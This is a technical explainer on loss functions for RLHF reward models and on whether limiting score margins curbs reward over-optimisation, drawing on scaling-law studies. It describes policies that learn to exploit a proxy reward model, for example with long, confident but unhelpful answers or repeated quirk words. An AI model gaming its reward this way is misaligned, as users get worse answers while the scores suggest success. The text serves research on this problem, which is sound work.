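# Loss functions for reward models, and whether penalising excessive confidence reduces reward over-optimisation

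## How reward models are trained and what over-optimisation is

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and gives the response a single numerical score. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person or another AI system has picked the better of two responses, and then train a language model to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because much of what people want from a chatbot is easy to recognise when comparing two examples but hard to write down as a rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as one part of a longer training process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result.

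A reward model's score is only an estimate of what people want. When developers train a language model against it for too long, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. This is called over-optimisation. Some proposed remedies change the loss function, the formula that measures how wrong the reward model was on each comparison between responses. Researchers who propose this think the usual formula drives scores too far apart, and that a more restrained one would do less harm when a language model is trained against those scores.

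### From a comparison to a score

The standard example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labellers. For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses contains K(K - 1)/2 pairs, so ranking nine responses gives 36 comparisons. Each comparison records which response the labeller preferred, but not how strongly.

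These choices are noisy. Any two of the labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had already fine-tuned on example answers. They removed the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, and had the network output a single number, the score, instead. The network scores the preferred and rejected responses separately. The margin, written Δ, is the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score.

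A margin has to become a probability before anyone can compare it with a human choice, and the Bradley-Terry model of 1952 supplies the conversion. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, divide top and bottom by the winner's strength, and the probability becomes

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(-Δ)).

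A margin of 0 is a coin toss. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first response, a margin of 2 to 88%, and a margin of 4 to 98%. Training then looks for the network weights under which the recorded choices are most probable, which amounts to minimising the average of -log σ(Δ), or equivalently

log(1 + e^(-Δ)).

This is the logistic loss. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the loss, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the labellers' own example answers averaged zero.

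They also found that the reward model overfitted within a single pass when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, because each response appeared in several pairs. Putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step prevented this. Lambert says one pass over the data is the most common practice today, also to avoid overfitting.

To test how well reward models predict the choices of new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the labellers they were trained on. This accuracy is close to the rate at which labellers agree with each other, so the comparisons leave little room to do better by this measure.

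### From a score to a language model

The language model in training is the policy, and a frozen copy of its starting point is the reference policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left to itself this process can carry the policy a long way from where it began, so developers subtract a penalty. The objective is

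expected score - β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A larger weight β penalises this divergence more strongly. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

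This objective has an exact solution. For a prompt x, the best policy gives response y the probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses and makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short. For a single prompt, the objective rearranges into β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to π*. The first part does not depend on the policy, and the second is smallest, at zero, when the policy equals π*. Nobody can compute Z(x) directly, because there are far too many possible responses, which is why developers approach the solution by reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this: they turned the formula inside out, expressed the score through the policy's own probabilities, and trained the policy on the comparisons with no separate reward model at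 all. This is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, the best known of the direct alignment methods.

The solution also shows why the size of the scores matters. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and one scores 1 point higher than the other. The reward model then predicts a 73% chance that a labeller would prefer the higher-scoring response. With β at 0.1, the best policy makes that response e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. If the margin is 2 points, the factor is nearly 500 million.

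A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which does not train the policy. The policy samples n responses, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the reference policy can be calculated without measurement as log n - (n - 1)/n, which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Because best-of-n depends only on which score is highest, doubling every score does not affect its choice, although it would greatly change the solution above.

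### Measuring over-optimisation

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting but is a different fault. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples of the same task. Lambert's *Over Optimization* explains that an over-optimised policy does get better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score no longer tracks what people wanted. Its examples are long, confident-sounding answers that help nobody, and rare words repeated because some quirk of the reward model favours them. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, a principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

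Researchers had often seen over-optimisation before anyone measured it carefully. Measuring it was expensive because each point on a curve of true quality needs many fresh human judgements. Modern measurement begins with Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who replaced the human judges with a reward model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" reward model, treating its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers held back 10% of these for testing. They used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, by PPO or by best-of-n, and recorded the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

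The gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as the winner, however small the difference, so the proxies' training labels did not distinguish near ties from clear wins. Gao and colleagues knew that this produced badly calibrated scores, and after the experiments they rescaled each proxy to fit labels that reflected the gold model's uncertainty.

In every case the gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let the gold score start at zero. For best-of-n the curve that fitted was

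R(d) = d(α - βd),

and for reinforcement learning

R(d) = d(α - β log d).

α and β are constants fitted to the data, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, no better than the untrained policy, at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β - 1) and falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. The researchers acknowledge that this curve cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

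Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. Its prediction held when they later ran the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

They then varied the ingredients in turn.

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. In reinforcement learning α could stay fixed for all sizes while β shrank, so a bigger reward model mainly postponed the decline.
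- **Amount of data.** Below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance, whatever their size. Above that, more data meant better gold scores and less over-optimisation, though the constants followed no clean rule. Four passes over the same data did nothing for the gold score, while a single pass over four times as much data helped a good deal.
- **Size of the policy.** A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, having started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same too.
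- **Method.** Reinforcement learning used up far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same point, which makes KL a poor yardstick for comparing different methods.

They ran most of the reinforcement learning with no KL penalty, having found that it acted much like stopping early.

In one example from the experiment, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of -0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. A single prompt proves little, and the clean curves appear only in averages over many prompts. But the pothole score illustrates that the gold model is also a learned network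 with its own biases. The experiment measures the gap between proxy and gold scores, but not any further gap between gold scores and what people actually want.

Gao and colleagues consider why the gold score falls instead of levelling off. In the simplest case, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variances, half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is noise, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. They attribute most of the fall to distribution shift, an interpretation they did not test separately. On this account, the policy starts to write text unlike anything in the comparisons, where the patterns the proxy learned no longer hold. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would learn to reward length and would keep rewarding it well past the point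 where length helps. If this interpretation is right, anyone who blames the loss function has to show that a different loss would change the scores of responses unlike the training data, as well as those of the pairs in the dataset.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with win rates judged by GPT-4 standing in for the gold score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), returns to the effect of data, which the 2022 experiments did not fully settle. A 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The peak gold score grew roughly as the square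 root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 comparisons and 300,000. The trend held when the researchers made the labels noisy enough to flip a third of them. For the smallest proxies a plain logarithm fits about as well, so support for the square root comes more from the paper's theory and the larger models. Under either fit, how far a policy can safely move from its starting point depends on how much information the comparisons provide, and that distance grows slowly as comparisons are added.

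### The case against the logistic loss

Gao, Schulman and Hilton kept to the InstructGPT setting throughout, and Aouad and colleagues trained every proxy with the logistic loss, so neither group tested a reward model trained with a different loss. The logistic loss may contribute to over-optimisation because it never reaches zero. It falls from 0.13 at a margin of 2 to 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8, so training can always reduce it by pushing the two scores further apart, even on a pair the reward model already ranks correctly. Other losses stop falling once the margin is large enough, or start to rise.

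The agreement rate in InstructGPT allows a rough estimate of how large a margin the data justify. If all pairs were equally hard and the labellers judged independently, 72.6% agreement would mean that each labeller picks the more popular response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.6. With many labels for each pair, the logistic loss would settle near that value, because the dissenting votes would penalise a larger margin. With one label for each pair, the data may contain no dissenting vote, and a network flexible enough to fit the pair can keep reducing the loss by widening the margin past 1.6. *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes how developers train the reward model as a classifier, with a loss designed to increase the distance between the two responses, and then use its raw output as the reward in reinforcement learning. Any exaggeration in the margin therefore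 carries over into the exponent e^(score/β).

The logistic loss may teach the reward model to give scores more extreme than the comparisons warrant, and the policy may then be optimised towards those exaggerated scores. This is plausible, but best-of-n sampling also over-optimises, and stretching all scores alike doesn't change which response it selects. To explain over-optimisation in best-of-n, the loss must also affect which responses score highest.

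"Confidence" in this argument means the size of the margin, a number used in training that users never see. The word also commonly refers to how sure a chatbot says it is, which Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They asked models to rate their certainty from 0 to 10 and found that the ratings clustered near the top after RLHF but were more varied before it. They traced this to reward models that favour stated certainty. Given two copies of the same good response, one with a high rating attached and one with a low rating, a widely used reward model preferred the high rating 2,884 times and the low one 89 times. This bias is about content and can exist at any size of margin, so a reward model with small, well-calibrated margins could still always favour the answer that states more certainty.

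## What each loss does to a confident prediction

Choosing a loss for a reward model means deciding how heavily to penalise each margin. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward modelling as ordinary binary classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label is the labeller's choice, and the prediction is the sign of the margin. Statisticians have designed losses for binary classification for decades, and a developer can substitute most of them for the logistic loss without changing anything else.

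### Six losses and their slopes

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares all the losses below. By convention, the hinge and squared losses here have a target margin of 1.

| Loss | Formula | Slope | Δ = -4 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(-Δ)) | -1/(1 + e^Δ) | 4.02 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
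| Hinge | max(0, 1 - Δ) | -1 below Δ = 1, then 0 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | (Δ - 1)² | 2(Δ - 1) | 25 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^Δ) | -e^Δ/(1 + e^Δ)² | 0.98 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.018 |
| Ramp | (1 - Δ)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 | -1/2 between -1 and 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unhinged | 1 - Δ | -1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | -3 |

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the margin grows. Training can lower the loss by widening the margin where the slope is negative and by narrowing it where the slope is positive. The size of the slope determines how strongly one pair affects the network's weights.

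The logistic and sigmoid losses are both functions of q = 1/(1 + e^Δ), which under the Bradley-Terry model is the probability that a labeller would choose the other response. The sigmoid loss is q itself, and the logistic loss is -log(1 - q). The two are almost equal when q is small, which is why both columns show 0.018 at a margin of 4. As q approaches 1, the sigmoid loss levels off at 1, while the logistic loss grows without limit.

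The losses differ mostly at large margins. Tang and colleagues show this by approximating each smooth loss near zero with a quadratic. For the logistic loss, the quadratic is 0.693 - Δ/2 + Δ²/8. At a margin of 1 it gives 0.318, close to the true value of 0.313. But the quadratic starts rising after a margin of 2 and is back at 0.693 by a margin of 4, where the true loss is 0.018. So the logistic loss resembles a squared loss when margins are small, but not when predictions are confident.

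### Three meanings of "penalising confidence"

Penalising confidence in a reward model could mean any of three changes to the loss, only one of which penalises large margins.

The hinge loss stops rewarding a wider margin once a pair's margin reaches 1. Beyond that point, the pair's loss and slope are both zero, so the pair has no effect on training. This removes the incentive to widen the margin, but if training on other pairs pushes it to 10 or 40, the hinge loss does nothing to reduce it.

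The squared loss pushes a large correct margin back down. At a margin of 4 its slope is +6, three times as steep as at a tie and in the opposite direction. This makes it the only two-sided loss of the six. A correct margin of 4 gives a loss of 9, the same as a margin of -2, where the reward model ranks the pair the wrong way round.

The remaining option is to cap the loss on a confident mistake, as the sigmoid and ramp losses do, so that no pair contributes more than 1. The cap does nothing to large margins in the right direction, although it is sometimes described as a defence against overconfidence. At a margin of 4, the sigmoid loss has almost the same value and slope as the logistic loss, so replacing one with the other barely changes training on a pair that the model already ranks correctly by that much. At a margin of -4, the logistic slope is -0.98 and the sigmoid slope is -0.018,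 about 55 times weaker, so the pair has little effect on training. This helps if the pair is mislabelled, but if the label is correct, the reward model's mistake goes largely uncorrected.

The ramp loss is capped for confident mistakes, like the sigmoid loss, and flat for confident successes, like the hinge loss. The unhinged loss has neither a cap nor a flat stretch. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) named it in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* because it is the hinge loss without the floor at zero. It keeps falling at the same rate as the margin grows, so a correct margin of 100 gives a loss of -99.

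Tang and colleagues sort losses by their slope at high margins. Under the logistic loss, margins keep growing, but the slope shrinks as they do. Margins stop growing under the hinge loss and come back down under the squared loss. The truncated quadratic loss, max(0, 1 - Δ)², is a smoother version of the hinge and also stops increasing the margin. They group the Savage loss, 1/(1 + e^Δ)², with the logistic loss. It is another bounded loss, with a maximum of 1, that keeps decreasing as the margin grows.

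### The best margin when labellers disagree

So far each pair has had one label. Suppose instead that many labellers judge the same pair and a share p of them choose the first response. Let Δ be the first response's score minus the second's. Those who chose the first response contribute the loss at Δ, and the others contribute the loss at -Δ, so the average is

p × loss(Δ) + (1 - p) × loss(-Δ).

The optimal margin for a pair is the one that minimises this average. A reward model trained with the loss would learn this margin if it had unlimited data and could assign any margin to any pair. We assume that p is above one half.

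The slope of the average logistic loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) - p. It is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so the optimal margin is log(p/(1 - p)), the log odds.

The average **hinge loss** is 1 - (2p - 1)Δ for Δ between -1 and 1. If the majority prefers the first response, this falls steadily as Δ grows. Beyond 1, the majority's loss is zero and the minority's keeps rising, so the optimal margin is exactly 1 unless the preference is unanimous. If the majority prefers the second response, the optimal margin is -1. The general formula is sign(2p - 1).

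**Squared.** The average works out to Δ² - 2(2p - 1)Δ + 1, and its lowest point is at 2p - 1.

The average sigmoid loss is p - (2p - 1)σ(Δ). It falls towards 1 - p as Δ grows but never reaches it, so no finite Δ minimises the loss.

| Loss | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.41 | 2.20 | 4.60 | no finite value |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 or more |
| Squared | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 1 |
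| Sigmoid | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |
| Ramp | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more | 1 or more |
| Unhinged | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value | no finite value |

*On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2019) has a similar table that gives sign(2p - 1) for the sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses too, but it limits the classifier's output to between -1 and 1, and the best value is then at the limit. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that the optimal output for the unhinged loss with any limit B is B or -B. An ordinary reward model has no such limit, and if a developer adds one, the size of the margins reflects the choice of B and doesn't measure how far labellers agreed.

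Dissenting votes limit the margin under the logistic loss, as the estimate from InstructGPT's agreement rate suggested. With p = 0.9 and a margin of 4, nine votes in ten each push the margin up with a slope of only 0.018, while the dissenting vote pulls it down with a slope of 0.98. The net effect is to bring the margin back to 2.20, where the average loss is 0.33, compared with 0.42 at a margin of 4.

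Under the sigmoid loss, dissenting votes do not limit the margin. At p = 0.9, the average loss falls from 0.18 at a margin of 2.20 to 0.11 at a margin of 4. This happens because the sigmoid losses at Δ and -Δ always add up to 1. Each dissenting vote therefore combines with one majority vote to give a constant, and the remaining votes all favour a larger margin. The ramp and unhinged losses have the same symmetry (with a different constant for the unhinged loss), which makes them attractive to researchers working with mislabelled pairs. But the symmetry makes the sigmoid loss a poor way to get more modest scores, because the average loss keeps falling as the margin grows without limit, whether the majority is 60% or 99%.

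A bounded loss can have the same optimal margin as the logistic loss, log(p/(1 - p)). The Savage loss, which is not symmetric, is one example.

The hinge loss has a milder version of the problem. Its optimal margin is 1, which corresponds to 73% agreement in Bradley-Terry terms. For pairs with a narrower majority, the hinge loss produces a larger margin than the logistic loss does, more than twice as large at p = 0.6. For pairs with a wider majority, it produces a smaller, more cautious margin.

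The squared loss and the logistic loss express margins in different units. A squared-loss margin of 0.8 and a logistic margin of 2.20 both mean 90% agreement, so the smaller number is not a more cautious prediction. The conversion from agreement to margin differs at the extremes: between 90% and 99% agreement, the squared-loss margin grows by less than a quarter, while the logistic margin more than doubles.

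### When the labels never disagree

If one response is always preferred to the other (p = 1), the odds are infinite, and so is the optimal margin under the logistic loss. Tang and colleagues point out that the optimal margin is also infinite across a whole dataset if the network can separate all the preferred responses from all the rejected ones, even though the hinge loss would lead to similar decisions about which response is better.

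Margins grow slowly under the logistic loss. If training could move a single margin freely, at a speed equal to the slope, the margin would take about 58 units of time to go from 0 to 4 and another 2,930 to go from 4 to 8. This is only a rough guide, because a real network shares its weights between all pairs, but the margins of a reward model trained for one pass over the data will stop well short of infinity. How large they get depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on the loss.

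A single label for each pair may or may not act like a unanimous vote, depending on where the labels come from. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats an annotator as a random draw from the whole population of language users, so the label is "first response" with probability p. If a network sees many similar pairs and cannot memorise each one, the disagreement that a single label leaves out appears across the group's labels, and the average loss over the group has the same form as before.

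Liu and colleagues also propose recording disagreement directly in the label. An annotator could mark a response "slightly better", which the instructions would define as meaning that 75% of the population would prefer it. The logistic loss would then use p = 0.75, which gives an optimal margin of 1.10, while a tie would use p = 0.5, which gives a margin of zero. Liu and colleagues point out that the developers of Llama 3 collected four grades of preference, then merged the top two and discarded the rest.

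To test what such labels do, they fine-tuned two small reward models, from Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and used a 27-billion-parameter reward model as the source of the true probabilities. They then measured each small model's logistic loss against those probabilities. A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every pair a margin of zero would score 0.693.

One experiment used a single label for each pair, drawn at random according to the true probability. The Llama model's loss was 0.574, against 0.571 when it trained on the probabilities themselves, so using one label per pair did not visibly harm the size of the margins. Another experiment used 32,768 training pairs and varied the share of ties. With no ties, the loss was 1.04 for the Llama model and 6.48 for the Gemma model, far worse than for a model that always gives the two responses even odds. These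 models still picked the right response in 92% and 94% of familiar pairs, so their rankings were good even though their margins were far too large. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the losses fell to 0.33 and 0.60.

This is good evidence that the logistic loss can produce extreme margins and that a modest amount of recorded disagreement removes them. The evidence that this makes the reward model more accurate is weaker. With a quarter of the pairs tied, accuracy on familiar pairs rose by only about a percentage point. On RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons, the Llama model went from 76.6% to 76.7% and the Gemma model from 83.2% to 84.9%. With half the pairs tied, both did slightly worse than with no ties. Training on the full probabilities raised RewardBench accuracy by four or five points over single random labels, but the probabilities carry more information about each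 pair, and the margins were already reasonable with the random labels. Liu and colleagues did not train a language model against any of these reward models.

### Getting the probability back

A developer may want to know both which response people prefer and how strongly they prefer it. Statisticians call estimating p from a model's output class-probability estimation. It is possible when each value of p has a different optimal margin, because one can then calculate p from the margin. For the logistic loss, p = σ(Δ), and for the squared loss, p = (Δ + 1)/2. Nishimori and colleagues mark both as suitable, along with the exponential loss e^(-Δ), and mark the hinge, sigmoid, ramp and unhinged losses as unsuitable. With the hinge loss, for example, a margin of 1 could come from 51% agreement or 99%, so one cannot calculate p from it.

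If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the preference probability p also gives the difference between the two responses' true rewards, which is log(p/(1 - p)). Under the logistic loss, this difference is the margin. Under the squared loss, one would convert the margin to a probability and then take the log odds.

A reward model cannot set each margin separately, because it gives each response a single score. The margins therefore have to add up. If A is ahead of B by 2 and B is ahead of C by 2, then A is ahead of C by 4. Log odds add up the same way under the Bradley-Terry model. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the model implies that A beats C 98.8% of the time, and the three logistic margins are 2.20, 2.20 and 4.39.

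The optimal margins for the squared loss are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.98, which no three scores can produce because the first two do not add up to the third. If all three pairs are equally common, the best compromise is 0.59, 0.59 and 1.18, which converts back to probabilities of 80%, 80% and 109%. Tang and colleagues note that the scores measure each response's average win rate against responses from the same source, up to a constant (and, with a target of 1, a factor of two). Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the fitted scores can never be more than 2 apart, which is attractive if extreme scores are a concern. However, a response's score also depends on the responses it is compared with, so the same answer scores higher in a dataset full of poor answers than in one full of good ones.

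The hinge loss is worse because it can fail to preserve the ranking itself. Gao and Zhou (2012) proved this in *On the Consistency of AUC Pairwise Optimization* for models that score items one at a time and learn from pairs. For example, suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time, and A therefore beats C about 65% of the time, with all three pairs equally common. Each pair's hinge loss is lowest at a margin of 1, but if A is 1 ahead of B and B is 1 ahead of C, A must be 2 ahead of C. The scores with the lowest average loss put A 1 ahead of both B and C and leave those two level, however much data there is.

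This limits a theorem by Nishimori and colleagues, who show that any loss whose optimal margin always has the correct sign will rank responses correctly once training has fully minimised it, and that a correct ranking is enough for the resulting policy to improve on the reference policy. The hinge loss meets that condition, but the proof relies on a result about classifiers that can set each pair's margin independently. The ramp and sigmoid losses, which Nishimori and colleagues recommend, avoid this problem because they set no upper limit on the margin. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C minimise the ramp loss on all three pairs. Gao and Zhou prove that the logistic loss and the truncated quadratic loss, which is the hinge loss with its corner smoothed, both rank correctly in their setting. Like the hinge, the truncated quadratic stops rewarding a larger margin once it reaches 1, but its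 optimal margin for a contested pair is 2p - 1, so a wide majority still produces a larger margin than a narrow one.

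## Why a reward score is not a classifier's margin

The losses described above come from classification, where only the sign of the output matters after training. A spam filter sends a message to the spam folder whether it clears the threshold by 0.1 or 50, so extra margin is harmless. Reinforcement learning, however, maximises a reward model's output, so the size of that output affects how far the policy moves.

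Tang and colleagues express this as an equation. If π* is the best policy for a given reward model, the margin between responses A and B is

Δ = β × (log[π*(A)/π_ref(A)] - log[π*(B)/π_ref(B)]).

A margin of Δ shifts the policy's log odds between A and B by Δ/β. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and β is 1, the policy's log odds between them equal Δ.

| Margin | Odds of the better response | Its share of the best policy |
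|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
| 8 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% |

Three reward models that gave these margins would have the same pairwise accuracy, because each ranks the pair correctly. Most reward model benchmarks measure only this accuracy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy also counts every wrong ranking as equally harmful. The paper cites evidence that accuracy often correlates poorly with the quality of the language model after RLHF. Its own measures, which weight each wrong ranking by its likely harm, usually correlate better, though sometimes still weakly.

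The percentages in the table match the Bradley-Terry probabilities only because β is 1. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 gives odds of about 22,000 to 1, so even a perfectly calibrated reward model can produce a policy that almost never writes the response that 27% of labellers prefer.

### What the comparisons leave open

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states that adding a separate constant to each prompt's scores leaves the Bradley-Terry probabilities unchanged. A score of 3 for a poem and 1 for some tax advice therefore doesn't show that the poem is the better response.

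Adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect the best policy. It multiplies e^(r/β) by the same factor for each response, and dividing by Z(x) removes that factor. DPO relies on the same cancellation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a policy determines its implicit reward only up to the constant β log Z(x), which cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's.

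Comparing responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to each other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) recommends such comparisons for another reason. Two responses to the same prompt are often too similar to rank reliably, and in the paper's experiments, comparisons across prompts helped most when responses to the same prompt were this similar.

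The scale of the scores matters more. Scores enter the formula for the best policy only as r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If a loss makes all scores twice as large as they should be, a developer can correct for this by doubling β. A new loss that only shrinks every score by the same factor therefore has no advantage over a larger β.

Doubling the scores preserves the order of the responses, so knowing the correct order does not determine the scale. The logistic loss sets the scale from disagreement between labellers. As Sun and colleagues explain, this assumes that each labeller judges a response by its true value plus a personal bias, and that the difference between a labeller's biases for two responses follows a standard logistic distribution. Scores are therefore measured in units of labeller noise. If more careful labellers had biases half as large, the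 margins would double for the same responses.

The margin also depends on the shape of the noise. If the difference in biases followed a standard normal distribution instead of a logistic one, 90% agreement would mean a margin of 1.28 and 99% agreement a margin of 2.33. The logistic margins are 1.7 times as large at 90% (2.20) and almost twice as large at 99% (4.60), so no single change to β converts one scale into the other.

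Scores are also hardest to estimate where labellers agree almost unanimously. Sun and colleagues' bound on the error in a learned margin contains the factor 1/(p(1 - p)), where p is a probability between the true and predicted ones. The factor is 4 for an evenly matched pair and 101 at 99% agreement. A reward model that predicts 99.9% instead of 99% is wrong by only 0.9 percentage points, which hardly matters for a classifier. But the error raises the margin by 2.3, which at β = 0.1 multiplies the policy's odds of producing the preferred response over the other by about 10 billion. Sun and colleagues conclude that labellers should compare responses of fairly similar quality.

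Some reinforcement learning algorithms remove both the constant and the scale. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean score and divides by their standard deviation, so doubling the raw scores has no effect. But *RRC* (2026), which proposes building rewards from rankings, notes that the relative gaps between scores still control the policy's updates. If four responses score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the second-best has a normalised score of 0.45, so training makes it more likely. If the best response scored 10 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the second-best would have a normalised score of -0.32, and training would make it less likely.

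### Small margins, wide scores

A hinge or squared loss with a target margin of 1 applies to pairs of responses, so the scores across many responses can still spread over a range much wider than 1.

InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine responses to a prompt at once. If nobody disputes a ranking of nine, the hinge loss reaches zero only if each response scores at least 1 above the next, so the best must score at least 8 above the worst. For k responses, the gap must be at least k - 1. With β at 1, a gap of 8 makes the best response 2,981 times as likely as the worst if the reference policy wrote them equally often.

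The squared loss, being two-sided, behaves differently. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with a target of 1. Let x be A's lead over B and y be B's lead over C. The total loss is

(x - 1)² + (y - 1)² + (x + y - 1)².

Setting the slopes to zero gives 2x + y = 2 and x + 2y = 2, so x and y are both 2/3 and A leads C by 4/3. The margins x and y each fall short of their targets by 1/3, and A's lead over C exceeds its target by 1/3.

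If the dataset includes every pair among k responses, minimising the squared loss puts neighbouring responses 2/k apart, for a range of 2(k - 1)/k. With nine responses, neighbours are 0.22 apart and the range is 1.78. But if labellers compared only neighbouring responses, scores 1 apart fit all eight pairs exactly, and the range is 8 again. The same loss can therefore make the range for the same nine responses more than four times as wide, depending on which pairs the labellers compared.

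Responses outside the dataset are a harder problem because no pairwise loss acts on them directly. A reward model that has learned to reward length, as in Gao and colleagues' account of distribution shift, might add one point for every 100 extra words. It would give a margin of 1 to training pairs that differ by 100 words, so both losses would be zero. A policy that learned to write 1,000 extra words would gain 10 points. A developer who wants to limit scores in such cases has to constrain the scores themselves, either during training or by capping them afterwards.

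### Errors of size and errors of order

A reward model can rank a set of responses in the wrong order, or it can rank them correctly but put the wrong gaps between their scores.

Suppose the reference policy writes a certain bad response once in a thousand times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 points above all the others, which have equal scores. With β at 1, the best policy writes the bad response 96% of the time. If the lead is only 2 points, it writes it only 0.7% of the time. This is the best case for restraining scores, since the ranking is just as wrong but the damage almost disappears. But the benefit depends on β. If a developer lowers β to 0.2 to get more improvement out of the smaller scores, the best policy again writes the bad response 96% of the time.

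Errors in the size of score gaps are much less harmful if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. If the best response leads by 10 points when it should lead by 1, the policy will write it too often and lose variety, but the response is still the best one. The policy still improves on the reference policy, by the theorem of Nishimori and colleagues. On this account, exaggerated scores do most of their damage by amplifying ranking errors that the reward model already makes.

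Best-of-n removes the effect of size altogether. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive the probability that it returns a given response. If each response has a different score, the formula simplifies to

(F + π_ref)^n - F^n,

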